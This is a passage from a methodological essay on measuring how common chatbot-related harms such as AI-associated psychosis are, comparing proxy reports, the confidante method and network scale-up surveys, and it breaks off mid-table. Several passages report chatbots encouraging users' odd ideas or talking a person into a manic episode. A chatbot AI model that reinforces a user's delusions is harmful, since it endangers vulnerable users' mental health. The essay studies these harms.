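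Parents also reported more physical attacks on 14- and 15-year-olds than the children did, 53% against 32%. Some children seem to have dismissed incidents as minor or as playing around when their parents took them seriously. In such cases the parent and child disagree about what counts as an attack, and it isn't obvious that the child is right. The agency had considered adjusting its proxy interviews for crimes that parents miss, but dropped the idea when it found errors in both directions. Parents' confidence was also not a very good indicator of how much they knew. Of the 91 parents, 58 were very confident in their answers, while 46 children said their parents knew about everything they had described.

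### Suicidal thoughts and psychiatric illness

Suicidal thoughts may leave no outward sign, so even someone close to the person may miss them. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* compared young people's answers with those of their caregivers. In 5.0% of pairs, both reported that the young person had thought of killing themselves. In 8.3% only the young person reported this, and in 2.5% only the caregiver did. The caregivers therefore identified about 38% of the young people who reported such thoughts, and 28% of those who reported thoughts of death in general.

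Parents did somewhat better in *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents*, a study of a small clinical sample. Of 34 adolescents, 23 reported suicidal ideas or behaviour, and parents reported it in 13 of those 23, a sensitivity of 57%. Parents missed it in the other ten, although they presumably had more reason than most to watch for it. They also reported suicidality in two of the 11 adolescents who denied it.

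Choosing a better relative to ask will not always help, because sometimes nobody else knows. In *Young children with psychotic symptoms and risk for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, five of the six children who had made a suicide plan had never told anyone they might kill themselves, though this is a tiny number of children. A review, *Parents of Adolescents Who Experience Suicidal Phenomena*, found that even among parents who knew about the suicidal behaviour, some did not realise how serious it was.

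Caregivers rarely reported suicidal thoughts that the young person denied. In the study of Latinx families, the specificity of caregivers' reports was about 97%. At that specificity, false reports of a harm affecting one person in 1,000 would still far outnumber true ones. The true specificity could be higher, because some of the apparent false positives may be real cases that the young person concealed, but it would have to be much higher for the estimate to be usable.

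Simple agreement between informant and subject can also be misleading when a harm is uncommon. *Brain structural associations with depression in a large early adolescent sample* compared caregivers' and children's reports of the child's depressive symptoms. The two reports differed by at most one level of severity in 7,802 of about 8,600 pairs, but in 7,408 of those pairs both people had reported less than mild symptoms. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.06. Informants who missed every case of an uncommon harm would still agree with most subjects, because most subjects would not have experienced it.

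Adults can also overreport disorders in their relatives. *Familial risk for depressive and anxiety disorders* describes a Dutch study that first asked about family history with one yes/no question. Among people who had had depression or an anxiety disorder, 79.2% reported a family history, as did 71.9% of healthy participants. The paper calls these figures improbably high, given that 26.8% of the Dutch population have had one of the disorders. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 26.8% is the rate for one person, while a family history counts any parent or sibling who has been ill. If someone has four such relatives, each with an independent 26.8% chance, the probability that at least one has been ill is 71%.

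The earlier research that the paper cites has better evidence of exaggeration. It found that people with a disorder tend to over-report the same disorder in their relatives. Similarly, a woman who has come through a delusional spiral with a chatbot may be quick to recognise one in her brother, but may also see one when he is just using ChatGPT a lot.

### The confidante method

Relatives may be the wrong people to ask about a secret that someone would rather tell a friend. Because many women will not disclose an abortion to an interviewer, researchers have developed a way of asking friends. In *Social network-based measurement of abortion incidence*, Bell, Shankar and colleagues (2020) used this method in surveys of women aged 15 to 49 in Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Indian state of Rajasthan.

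The interviewer asked each respondent to think of the two women in that age range she was closest to and exchanged very personal information with. The respondent gave each friend a made-up name. The interviewer brought up abortion only after this, so that respondents would not choose friends because they had had one. The interviewer then asked about each friend's abortions, followed by the respondent's own and whether she had told these friends about them.

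The results, in abortions per 1,000 women per year, were:

| Place | Respondents about themselves | Respondents about their closest confidante, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 18.7 | 35.1 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 18.8 | 31.5 |
| Rajasthan | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The higher rates for friends suggest that women found it easier to report someone else's abortion. But the method also assumes that friends know about each other's abortions and are representative of women in general, and neither assumption holds very well. *The confidante method to measure abortion* (Owolabi, Giorgio and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed surveys from seven places and found that women who reported an abortion had told between 41% (Nigeria) and 57% (Rajasthan) of their confidantes about it.

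One correction is to divide the rate for confidantes by the share who had been told, which at least doubled the estimate everywhere. Nigeria's rose to 63 per 1,000, compared with the 35 that Bell and colleagues had obtained from the same survey, and Ghana's reached 99.8, which Owolabi and colleagues consider implausibly high. The correction assumes that women who admit an abortion to an interviewer are typical in how much they tell their friends. It is too small if women who hide an abortion from the interviewer also hide it from friends, and too large if friends often find out without being told. The interviews alone are not enough to determine which error is bigger.

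Many women also named no confidante, including 49% in Java, Indonesia, and 47% in Nigeria. In most of the seven places, these women were older and less educated than the rest. Bell and colleagues used the answers of similar women to fill in for the missing confidantes, which works only if women without close friends have experiences much like everyone else's.

A survey that asks people about their closest confidant would tend to miss anyone who has withdrawn from other people. This would be a serious problem for studying companion AI, because withdrawal is one of the harms to be counted. A man who has dropped his friends for a chatbot is unlikely to be anyone's closest confidant. Asking parents about a randomly chosen child avoids this problem, but they may know very little about his life if he rarely talks to them.

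### Accounts sent to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project, the Canadian support group, has collected first-hand and second-hand accounts of chatbot harm itself. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed forms that people had submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and forms with too little detail, they had 185 accounts. In 95 of these, people described their own experience, and the other 90 came from people who knew someone affected, including 40 parents, siblings or other first-degree relatives and 27 partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience recorded what each account mentioned.

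| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot used for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% |

The largest differences were in isolation, at 53.9 percentage points, and loss of insight, at 37.9. Relatives may see what the affected person cannot, which is very plausible for loss of insight. But the two columns cover different people, so nobody can check a relative's account against the subject's own, the way the crime survey's contractors did with parents and children.

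The two groups also came forward for different reasons. Someone who fills in a form about his own delusions has usually recovered enough to recognize them, whereas a wife may write because her husband still sees nothing wrong. All eight accounts that mentioned recovery were first-hand, and 24 of the 30 that described continuing symptoms were second-hand. Four accounts described the person's death by suicide and so could only be second-hand. Loss of insight would therefore be more common in the second-hand group even if every account were accurate.

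The forms also differed. The one for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated, then listed isolation again among the harms respondents could tick. This prompting could explain much of the 84.4%. The form did not ask why the person had used the chatbot or whether they had been suicidal, so the figures for companionship and suicidal thoughts may be low more because of these omissions than because relatives failed to notice. The difference in suicidal thoughts is also only between seven accounts and four, which could easily be due to chance.

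Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and say the data cannot be used to estimate prevalence. Such reports can give early warning of a new harm. In this self-selected group of accounts, 84.4% mentioned isolation, but that figure doesn't measure what share of affected people become isolated or what share of isolated people have relatives who notice.

### What relatives notice

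Relatives are probably best at reporting hospital admissions and job losses, because these are definite events that are hard to hide from people in the same home. The similar figures in the two Human Line Project groups fit this, though they don't prove it. Relatives should also be good at noticing withdrawal, because they are often the people the person withdraws from. Their specificity will be lower for withdrawal, since many healthy teenagers also spend evenings in their rooms. Delusions fall somewhere in between. A partner may recognise a delusion long before the person does, but only if the person talks about it.

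Relatives are poor at detecting private suicidal thoughts. Secret attachments to a chatbot are probably just as hard to detect, although there is less evidence for this. Romantic attachment appeared in seven first-hand and eight second-hand accounts. Only relatives who had found out about an attachment could report it, so the similar counts don't show that relatives know about these attachments as often as users do.

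To report any of these harms, a relative also has to know about the chatbot use. Suppose that parents notice 90% of their teenagers' hospital admissions and know about chatbot use in 80% of cases, the maximum consistent with Pew's figures. If the two are independent, parents can connect 72% of the relevant admissions with a chatbot. The share could be higher if a crisis reveals the chats, or lower if the teenager used the chatbot in secret.

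A survey of relatives would do better to ask about the event and the chatbot separately than to ask whether a chatbot harmed someone. "Was your brother admitted to a psychiatric hospital in the past year?" has a fairly clear answer, and a separate question about chatbots can include "not sure" as an option. Researchers could then interview some of the people described, and have a clinician assess those whose answers about delusions conflict with their relative's. To learn about suicidal thoughts, they would still need to ask the person directly.

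Proxy interviews still require very large samples to study rare harms. Each interview covers only one person, so finding 100 cases of a harm that affects one adult in 10,000 would take a million interviews. The confidante method covers three people, counting the respondent, and would take about 333,000. Network scale-up covers hundreds of people per interview, but the respondent knows most of them far less well than a spouse or a child.

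## Asking how many affected people someone knows

A survey that asks 4,000 people about their acquaintances, at about 300 each, covers more than a million people, enough to detect a harm that affects one person in 10,000. But the researcher has to work out how many people each respondent's answer actually covers.

Such surveys ask respondents either whether they know anyone affected or how many affected people they know. The yes-or-no question is quicker, but its results are easy to misread.

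### What "know someone" figures imply

Let p be the share of people affected and d the number of people a respondent knows. Each acquaintance has a chance of 1 − p of being unaffected. If cases occur independently of one another, the chance that all d acquaintances are unaffected is (1 − p)^d, so

share who know someone affected = 1 − (1 − p)^d

The table gives this share for three rates and three sizes of circle.

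| True rate | Respondents know 10 people | Respondents know 150 | Respondents know 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 14% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.8% |

A headline could truthfully report that 45% of people know someone affected when the harm has reached only one person in a thousand. To get from the headline back to the rate, one solves for p:

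p = 1 − (1 − share)^(1/d)

This requires a value for d, which depends on how the question defines the circle and how respondents understand it.

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,030 US high-school students by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a group that campaigns for digital rights. Nineteen per cent said that they or a friend of theirs had talked with AI during the past school year to have a romantic relationship, and 42% said the same about having AI as a friend or companion. The group's press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, uses "a friend of theirs" in its list of findings but the looser "someone they know" in its subheading. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, used the looser wording throughout its opening.

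If each student reports on themselves and ten friends, 19% implies that about 1.9% of students had a romance with AI. The implied rate is 3.5% with five friends and 1.0% with twenty. These rates are close to the roughly 2.4% of internet-using adults who reported romantic chat in the Elon survey. If the students had been reporting on 300 acquaintances, 19% would imply only 0.07%, so changing "friend" to "someone they know" lowers the implied rate by a factor of nearly 30.

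None of these figures is a reliable estimate, because a student who said yes could have meant themselves or a friend. If every student who said yes meant themselves, the true rate would be 19%. Separate questions about students and their friends would have let researchers compare self-reports with second-hand reports from the same sample.

Students who reported many uses of AI at their school were also more likely to say yes to the romance question (32%, compared with 9% of those who reported few or none). Schools that use AI heavily may have more students with AI partners. But Laird and colleagues grouped students by how many school uses they had ticked, so anyone who ticked everything would end up in the heavy-use group and also report a romance.

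Another item in the survey is closer to a harm. Sixteen per cent said that they or someone they know had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that it hurt their studies. This implies that about 1 student in 870 had done so if respondents were answering for 150 acquaintances, or about 1 in 64 if they thought only of ten friends.

The highest published figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that surveys people around the world about AI. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* uses what it calls semi-representative samples of 1,033 and 1,055 people. 13.7% of respondents reported seeing reality-distorting effects from AI in a close friend or partner. When the question also covered relatives, coworkers, casual acquaintances and online contacts, nearly 60% knew someone who had shared or shown signs of "a deeply concerning experience" related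 to chatbots.

The number of people someone knows is large because it includes casual acquaintances. *A sample size heuristic for network scale-up studies* (Josephs, Feehan and Crawford, 2021) lists seven surveys in which the average respondent knew between 137 people (in Taiyuan, China) and 604 (in Nebraska). CIP's 60% implies that about 0.6% of people had such an experience if d = 150, and about 0.15% if d = 600.

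People have few close friends, so the 13.7% implies a higher rate. If respondents had five close friends or partners on average, the rate is 2.9%, nearly five times the 0.6% from the wider circle. The difference in wording does not obviously explain this, since "a deeply concerning experience" sounds at least as broad as "reality-distorting effects" and should have attracted more yeses. People may notice more about a partner than about a coworker. False yeses would also distort the smaller figure more. If 10% of respondents would have said yes to either question regardless of the truth, removing them cuts the 13.7% to about 4% but the 60% only to about 56%, and most of the gap between the two rates disappears. Slightly more than 10% of young adults in an opt-in sample falsely answered yes to Pew's question about nuclear submarines.

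The "know someone" formula assumes that cases are spread evenly across people's social circles, but many conditions are not. *How Many People Do You Know?* (McCormick, Salganik and Zheng, 2010) cites a US telephone survey that asked respondents how many men they knew in state or federal prison. The average was 1.0, but the variance was 8.0. If prisoners were spread evenly, the variance would be about the same as the average, and around 63% of people would know at least one. With a variance of 8, the distribution researchers usually fit to such data gives only 26%. Applied to that 26%, the formula would give an average of 0.3 prisoners known per person, less than a third of the true average. AI-related harms may also cluster, for example among people who work in technology or belong to the same online forums, and the formula would then give too low a rate.

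### Network scale-up

Asking respondents how many affected people they know avoids this problem, because clustering changes who knows the cases but not the average number known. The network scale-up method is built on this question. It began after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, when the official registry was missing reports of deaths, according to *Using Social Networks to Estimate the Number of COVID-19 Cases*. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) recounts that one of a group of researchers in Mexico soon afterwards went around the city asking people how many of the dead they had known. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and three colleagues published the method in 1989.

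Their original calculation used only the share of people who knew nobody who had died. It averaged the formula above over people with different numbers of acquaintances. They didn't need to know those numbers because they compared the dead with groups of recorded size. If fewer people know an earthquake victim than know a doctor, there are presumably fewer victims than doctors. Repeating the comparison with other groups gives upper and lower limits on the number of deaths.

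Later versions used the counts themselves. Imagine that any two people in a population have the same small chance of knowing each other. A respondent then knows that fraction of the whole population, and the same fraction of the affected group. Dividing one by the other cancels the unknown chance and leaves the affected share of the population. Across all respondents, the estimate is

estimated prevalence = total cases reported / total contacts

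McCormick gives an example in *Indirect network methods*. If respondents know 300 people on average, and two of those 300 were injured in an earthquake, then about 2/300 of the population, or 0.67%, was injured.

The estimator divides the total number of reported cases by the total number of people the respondents know. Averaging each respondent's own rate instead would give people with small circles a lot of influence. If one respondent knows 50 people, another knows 950, and each reports one case, pooling gives two cases in 1,000, or 0.2%. The individual rates are 2% and about 0.1%, which average to roughly 1%.

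### Measuring how many people someone knows

Few people could say how many others they know, so researchers estimate the number from how many they know in groups of known size. McCormick and colleagues use the example of a woman who knows three of the 3.6 million women who gave birth in the United States in the past year, or about one in 1.2 million. If she knows the same fraction of the whole population of about 300 million, she knows 250 people.

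A single group gives a very rough answer. For someone who really knows 750 people, the standard error from the question about births is about 250. Adding questions about twins, diabetics and people called Michael brings the total size of the groups to 18.6 million and cuts the standard error to about 100. The formula for several groups adds up the answers and the group sizes:

personal network size = population × (people known in all the groups) / (combined size of the groups)

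*From hidden populations to social structure* (Lubbers, Völker and Bojanowski, 2026), a review of 301 studies, repeats an earlier recommendation to use at least 20 such groups. First names work well because people rarely know someone without knowing their name. The names should be fairly rare, since people lose count of acquaintances with common ones, and should together cover both sexes and all ages. Researchers can also ask how many people the respondent knows in each part of life, such as family, work and the neighbourhood, and add up the answers.

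These estimates depend on what "know" means. Under a common definition, used by McCormick and colleagues, a respondent knows someone if the two know each other by sight or name, the respondent could contact the person, they have been in contact in the past two years, and the person lives in the United States. Estimates of the average number of people an American knows still vary widely. An analysis of the telephone survey that included the question about prisoners put it at 750, while an HIV study listed by Josephs and colleagues put it at 286. If a survey counts cases but takes its network size from earlier research, using 750 instead of 286 cuts the estimated prevalence by more than half.

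A stricter definition of knowing someone, such as having shared a meal or a drink with them in the past year, can be more accurate because people know more about those they eat with. But it also reduces the number of people each respondent can report on. Lubbers and colleagues advise against it for very rare groups, since nearly every respondent would answer zero.

### Sampling error

When cases are rare and spread evenly, the standard error of the estimate is

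standard error = √(prevalence / total contacts)

The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is one divided by the square root of the number of cases reported. A survey that finds 100 cases has a standard error of 10% of the estimate, however many interviews it conducts.

Josephs and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many interviews a study needs:

interviews = (1.96 / margin of error)² / (prevalence × personal network size)

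Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people and each respondent knows 300 people. Estimating the harm's frequency to within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,200 interviews, compared with roughly a million in a direct survey. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 12,800 interviews.

If cases of AI-associated psychosis clustered as strongly as prisoners do, the variance would be up to eight times as large and the study would need up to eight times as many interviews, or about 25,600 for the 20% margin. When Josephs and colleagues tested their formula on simulated networks, it worked in several types of network but underestimated the error for rare groups in networks with very popular members or separate communities. The formula also leaves out any error in the estimate of network size. That error shrinks as the sample grows only if the survey itself measures network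 size.

### The assumptions

The basic method assumes that people mix at random, that they know which of their acquaintances are affected, and that they recall them accurately.

People don't mix at random. Doctors know other doctors, and a woman of 30 knows more new mothers than a man of 80 does. A representative sample largely corrects for this, because it includes people who know more new mothers than average as well as people who know fewer. A sample that leaves some groups out can give a biased estimate. Laga and colleagues mention a scale-up study that estimated an unusually high rate of HIV because it had interviewed only people in Florida. A survey of software engineers could misestimate the rate of chatbot harms for the same reason.

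Even a representative sample will underestimate the rate if affected people know fewer others than average, because fewer respondents will know them. People in a delusional spiral, for example, often withdraw from other people. If they have half as many contacts as everyone else, the estimate will be half the true rate.

Assuming that respondents know which of their contacts are affected is just as unrealistic. A respondent can know someone for years without learning about a psychiatric admission, and Laga and colleagues report that even many twins, diabetics and widowed people have acquaintances who don't know. These missed cases make the estimate too low. If researchers can measure the visibility, which is the share of an affected person's contacts who know, they can divide the estimate by it to correct for this.

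Recall errors can make the estimate too high. Respondents often have about 30 seconds to go through everyone they know. They tend to undercount large groups, such as people called Michael, and overcount small ones, such as people who died by suicide. A breakdown involving a chatbot is rare and memorable, so a respondent may report one that happened to a friend's cousin, whom they would not have thought of when asked about first names.

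These errors partly offset one another, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. UNAIDS and the World Health Organization still described the method as "under-development" in 2010. Lubbers and colleagues argue that much of the later scepticism is about studies that used the simplest estimators, and that newer models that adjust for the biases should be tested more fairly.

### Scott Alexander's survey

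Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied the simplest version of network scale-up to AI-associated psychosis in 2025. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis, which covered the respondent, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% of the 4,156 respondents said yes, and a few of them reported more than one case, for a total of 77.

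Alexander assumed that respondents had 50 relatives and co-workers on average, which with the 100 friends makes 150 people:

- total contacts = 4,156 × 150 = 623,400
- estimated prevalence = 77 / 623,400, or about 1 in 8,000

The count of 77 cases has a standard error of about 8.8, its square root, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 60 to 94 cases, or from 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 6,600. The yes-or-no formula gives nearly the same answer because hardly anyone knew more than one case. With d = 150, a share of 1.7% implies about 1 in 8,700.

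He treated the result as a yearly incidence, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. But the question asked whether someone had ever shown signs, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If the cases arose evenly over two years, the annual rate would be about 1 in 16,000. The denominator also includes people close to the respondents who didn't use chatbots, so the rate among users would be higher.

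In CIP's samples, 13.7% of people had seen reality-distorting effects in a close friend or partner, eight times the share of Alexander's readers who reported a case among about 150 people. Network size can't explain the gap, because CIP asked about a smaller circle, which should make the share lower. "Reality-distorting effects" may cover much more than psychosis, CIP's respondents may have been more careless, or people who answer surveys about AI may know more affected people than Alexander's readers do.

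### What the 77 cases were

Alexander also asked respondents to describe the cases, and 66 descriptions were clear enough for him to classify. Six did not sound like psychosis, for example because the person treated an AI as a romantic partner. He divided the other 60 as follows:

| Description | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | 19 |
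| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use, an obsession with conspiracy theories or PTSD | 19 |
| No risk factors mentioned, and strange ideas without clear psychosis | 16 |
| No risk factors mentioned, and now clearly psychotic | 6 |

Of the 16 people with strange ideas, some had become obsessed with crystals or with a mathematical theory of their own, and some thought their chatbot had "awoken", but they otherwise carried on mostly as normal.

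The last row covers people with no known vulnerability who became psychotic after using a chatbot, which is the case that worries people most. They are six of the 60, so Astral Codex Ten puts the strict incidence at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 people a year. With so few cases, chance alone makes this rate uncertain. If the 11 reports that Astral Codex Ten could not classify resembled the rest, a 95% interval for the strict rate, before any adjustment for the time period, runs from about 1 in 240,000 to about 1 in 40,000.

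The classification is less certain than it looks in the table, because Alexander did it alone from descriptions by friends. "No risk factors" means the respondent didn't mention any, and someone can easily be unaware of a friend's drug use or earlier breakdown. Some of the six may belong in other rows, which would lower the strict rate.

The choice of case definition matters more than any of this. The same 66 descriptions support several others, assuming again that the unclassified reports were similar:

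| Case definition | Classified cases | Rate among close contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Any description of psychosis or strange ideas | 60 | about 1 in 8,900 |
| The same, without the people who only had strange ideas | 44 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| The same, also without people who already had a psychotic illness | 25 | about 1 in 21,000 |
| The same, also without people with a major risk factor | 6 | about 1 in 89,000 |

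The third row takes for granted that the people with risk factors did become psychotic, which Alexander's categories don't establish.

None of these rows shows how many people chatbots harmed. The strict definition leaves out a man with well-controlled bipolar disorder whose chatbot talked him into a manic episode, but it includes a woman who would have had her first psychotic episode that month anyway. Alexander thinks that some of the people affected were already psychotic and became more so, others had odd ideas that a chatbot encouraged, and a small number lost sleep over a mildly odd belief, which set off a full manic episode. The strict figure estimates only how often psychosis appears without warning in a chatbot user. It is probably the most useful number for someone with no psychiatric history who wonders whether to worry.

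### Testing the method with twins and Michaels

The assumption of 150 contacts per person appears to be the weakest step in the calculation. People don't keep lists of their 100 closest friends, and many don't have 100 friends. To check the assumption, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin, and how many were named Michael. Dividing the answers by the same 150 contacts per person gave 0.3% for twins, against a true rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States. He was surprised at how well the estimates matched the true rates.

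The same answers can also provide an estimate of network size, as in a proper scale-up study. Respondents reported an average of 1.8 Michaels each (1.2% of 150). Because 1.3% of people in the country have that name, this implies that each respondent knows about 138 people. The same calculation for twins gives about 112. Using these values instead of 150 would put the rate of AI-associated psychosis between 1 in 6,100 and 1 in 7,500. Rounding makes the figure for twins especially imprecise, but an error in the network size probably changed the result by less than a factor of two.

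Two matches are still thin evidence that respondents count accurately. *Size estimation of key populations and ‘bridge populations’*, a scale-up study in Ukraine, compared its estimates for 23 groups with official figures. Ten estimates were between 0.7 and 1.5 times the official figure, nine were much too high and four were too low. If Alexander had picked two of those groups at random, the chance of both matching would have been about one in six. The study then dropped ten groups that fitted badly, and the remaining 13 agreed well with the official figures, as one would expect after removing most of the failures.

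The bigger limitation is that both checks use facts that people have little reason to hide. Everyone who knows a Michael knows his name. Some twins may not mention their twin to every colleague, which could explain why the figure for twins came out slightly low, but few are ashamed of being a twin. People have more reason to hide psychosis. If half of the people with AI-associated psychosis concealed it from everyone close to them, respondents would still have counted the same number of twins and Michaels, but the true rate of psychosis would be twice the estimate. Alexander accepts this and describes his figure as the incidence of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

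The checks also can't detect false reports. Respondents know whether a friend is named Michael, but they could easily mistake a friend's enthusiasm about ChatGPT, or an unrelated breakdown, for AI psychosis. They may also have considered more people when asked about psychosis. For Michaels they probably thought of people they see often, while for psychosis they may have remembered a dramatic story about anyone they had ever met. If each respondent was in effect drawing on 600 people for the psychosis question, the rate would be 1 in 32,000.

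A better check would use a rare, private psychiatric event whose true frequency is on record, such as a first hospital admission for psychosis in the past year. If respondents reported only a third as many admissions as the records imply, that would suggest they were missing a similar share of chatbot cases, at least among those serious enough for hospital. Also asking how many people they know with each of several rare first names would help show whether the shortfall arose because respondents were unaware of admissions or because their network size was estimated wrongly.

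### Is the estimate good to an order of magnitude?

Alexander notes that his blog's readers know more about AI than most people and are more willing to use it, but are also richer and better educated. He guesses that these differences roughly cancel, and adds that readers' friends and relatives are less unusual than the readers themselves. That is probably true, but many respondents still know software engineers. He found no difference between Americans and others, which is mildly reassuring, although American and foreign readers of the same blog may resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours.

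He also considers whether several readers might have reported the same person, and thinks it unlikely because his readers live all over the world. Overlap wouldn't bias a scale-up estimate, because the method counts both affected and unaffected people once for each respondent who knows them. But it would make the estimate less precise. If an average of two readers reported each case, the 77 reports would describe fewer than 40 people, and the sampling interval would widen to between about 1 in 11,800 and 1 in 6,200.

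His overall defence is that he meant the number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, at a time when nobody else had tried to study the condition. For the loose definition, this is fair as far as network size and sampling error are concerned, since neither is likely to throw the estimate off by close to a factor of ten. The defence is weaker for the strict definition, which depends on six second-hand descriptions.

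The survey puts a firmer upper limit than lower limit on how common AI-associated psychosis is. If it had affected 1 in 1,000 of the people close to these readers, there would have been about 620 cases for them to report. They reported 77, so for the rate to be that high, they would have to have missed about seven in eight cases. But if they wrongly suspected just 1 in 10,000 of their unaffected contacts, that would produce 62 of the 77 reports, and the remaining 15 would put the rate of noticed cases at about 1 in 42,000.

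## Correcting acquaintance counts for hidden cases and false reports

Basic network scale-up divides the number of cases respondents report by the number of people they know. This gives the right answer only if affected people have as many acquaintances as everyone else, and if all of those acquaintances know about the trouble and report it. Scott Alexander's estimate of 1 in 8,000 depends on both conditions. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2016) shows how to avoid relying on these conditions by dividing the reports by a different number.

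### Reports made equal reports received

When one person reports another as affected, the first makes a report and the second receives one, so the number of reports made across a whole population must equal the number received.

Feehan and Salganik illustrate this with seven people, two of whom inject drugs. If all seven were asked how many drug injectors they know, person 5, an injector, would report one, and three people would report person 5. If only person 5 reported the other injector, the group would make four reports, three about person 5 and one about the other injector, for an average of two per injector. Dividing the four reports by this average gives the correct number of injectors, two.

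The same reasoning works for a population of any size. The total number of reports received is the number of affected people multiplied by the average number each receives. Since reports made equal reports received,

number affected = total reports made / average reports received per affected person

It makes no difference that one injector is well known and the other almost invisible, or that some people know both and others neither.

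A random sample is enough to estimate the total number of reports. Suppose 4,000 adults sampled from a country with 250 million adults report 40 cases, or 0.01 each. At that rate, all the country's adults would make 2.5 million reports. If an average of 100 adults would report each affected person, 25,000 people are affected, or 1 for every 10,000 adults.

The average covers only reports from people the survey could have interviewed. The affected people do not have to be in that group, so adults can report on teenagers if researchers know how many adults would report each affected teenager.

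### Why the basic estimate goes wrong

The basic estimator divides by the number of people an ordinary person knows. If that number is 300 in the example above, the estimate is about 8,300 affected people, a third of the true number. Feehan and Salganik split the error into three factors.

The degree ratio, or relative network size, is the number of people an affected person knows divided by the number an ordinary person knows. If affected people know 200 others and everyone else knows 300, the ratio is 0.67. Visibility is the share of an affected person's acquaintances who know that the person is affected. If half of the 200 know and would say so, 100 people will report each case. Strictly, the correction should use the share who would report the case, which is lower than the share who know if some relatives keep quiet to protect the person.

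The third factor, the frame ratio, arises because surveys usually interview only adults. The basic estimator uses the average number of adults known by a member of the whole population, including children. Adults tend to know more adults than children do, so this average is too low for a harm that affects adults. If adults know 300 adults, children know 100, and three-quarters of the population are adults, the average is 250 and the frame ratio is 1.2, so the estimate is 20% too high. Feehan and Salganik remove this factor by measuring how many adults each adult knows and scaling up to the adult population.

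With all three,

corrected estimate = basic estimate / (frame ratio × relative network size × visibility)

A simulation study compared the basic and generalised methods on populations of 5,000 people, drawing 500 respondents and a separate sample of 30 affected people each time. In one set of simulations, half the population was available for interview, respondents reported half of their true links to affected people, and affected people mixed less than usual with others. The basic method estimated about 50 affected people, while the generalised method estimated 150, the true number.

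Affected people may also know one another, perhaps through an online forum. *Comparing the Robustness of Simple Network Scale-Up Method (NSUM) Estimators* (Kunke, Laga and colleagues, 2024) derives how much this clustering biases the simple estimators. When a group is very rare, the formulas reduce to the true rate multiplied by the chance that an affected and an unaffected person know each other, divided by the chance that two unaffected people do. Ties among affected people matter little because almost no respondents are affected themselves. Joining a forum for people with "awakened" chatbots therefore makes members harder to count only if they also lose touch with their old friends.

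### False reports

All three factors concern true cases. Respondents can also report people who are not affected, and Feehan and Salganik found no earlier scale-up research that had considered this. They correct for it by multiplying by the precision of the reports:

corrected estimate = basic estimate × precision / (frame ratio × relative network size × visibility)

Nobody has a practical way to measure precision. Killworth and colleagues tried to interview the people whom respondents reported, in what they called an "alter-chasing" study, but gave up because of the logistics. Researchers can also question a whole network and compare what people believe about their friends with what the friends say about themselves, as Goel and colleagues did with the political attitudes of thousands of people on Facebook. Feehan and Salganik doubt that such a study could include enough members of a rare,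 stigmatised group. They advise researchers to show how the estimate changes under different values of precision.

Finding a person reported to have AI-associated psychosis might not be enough to check the report, since the person may not recognise the delusion. A clinician would have to assess them, with their consent.

### Measuring visibility

*Estimating Population Size Using the Network Scale Up Method* (Maltiel, Raftery and colleagues, 2015) models the expected answer to "how many do you know?" for hidden groups as depending on prevalence multiplied by visibility, so the answers alone are not enough to estimate visibility. Maltiel and colleagues found that outside information about visibility greatly improved their estimates.

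The usual source is the affected people themselves. In interviews cited in Laga and colleagues' review of scale-up, HIV-positive people said that only 49% of their relatives knew about their infection. Asking someone about every acquaintance would take far too long, so in *The Game of Contacts* Salganik, Mello and colleagues devised a way to sample acquaintances.

They tried it on heavy drug users in Curitiba, a Brazilian city of 1.8 million people. Recruitment began with five drug users, who could each bring in up to three others for a small payment, and those recruits could then bring in more. Each participant drew a card from a shuffled deck of 24, each bearing a first name such as Sebastião, and said how many people of that name he knew. For each Sebastião, he placed a toy block on a board in a position that showed whether that Sebastião used drugs and whether that Sebastião knew that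 the participant did. The interviewer recorded the positions and cleared the board before the next card. In 294 interviews, participants placed blocks for 4,173 contacts.

First names work well for this because they are mostly unrelated to drug use, so the contacts are a rough sample of everyone the participant knows. Feehan and Salganik's general rule is that affected people should be as visible to the chosen contacts as they are to the survey population. Postal workers would be a reasonable choice, but drug counsellors would be a poor one, as would psychiatric nurses in a study of AI-associated psychosis.

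Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues (2018), in *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction*, collected results from several countries. These all came from the game of contacts:

| Group | Visibility |
|---|---|
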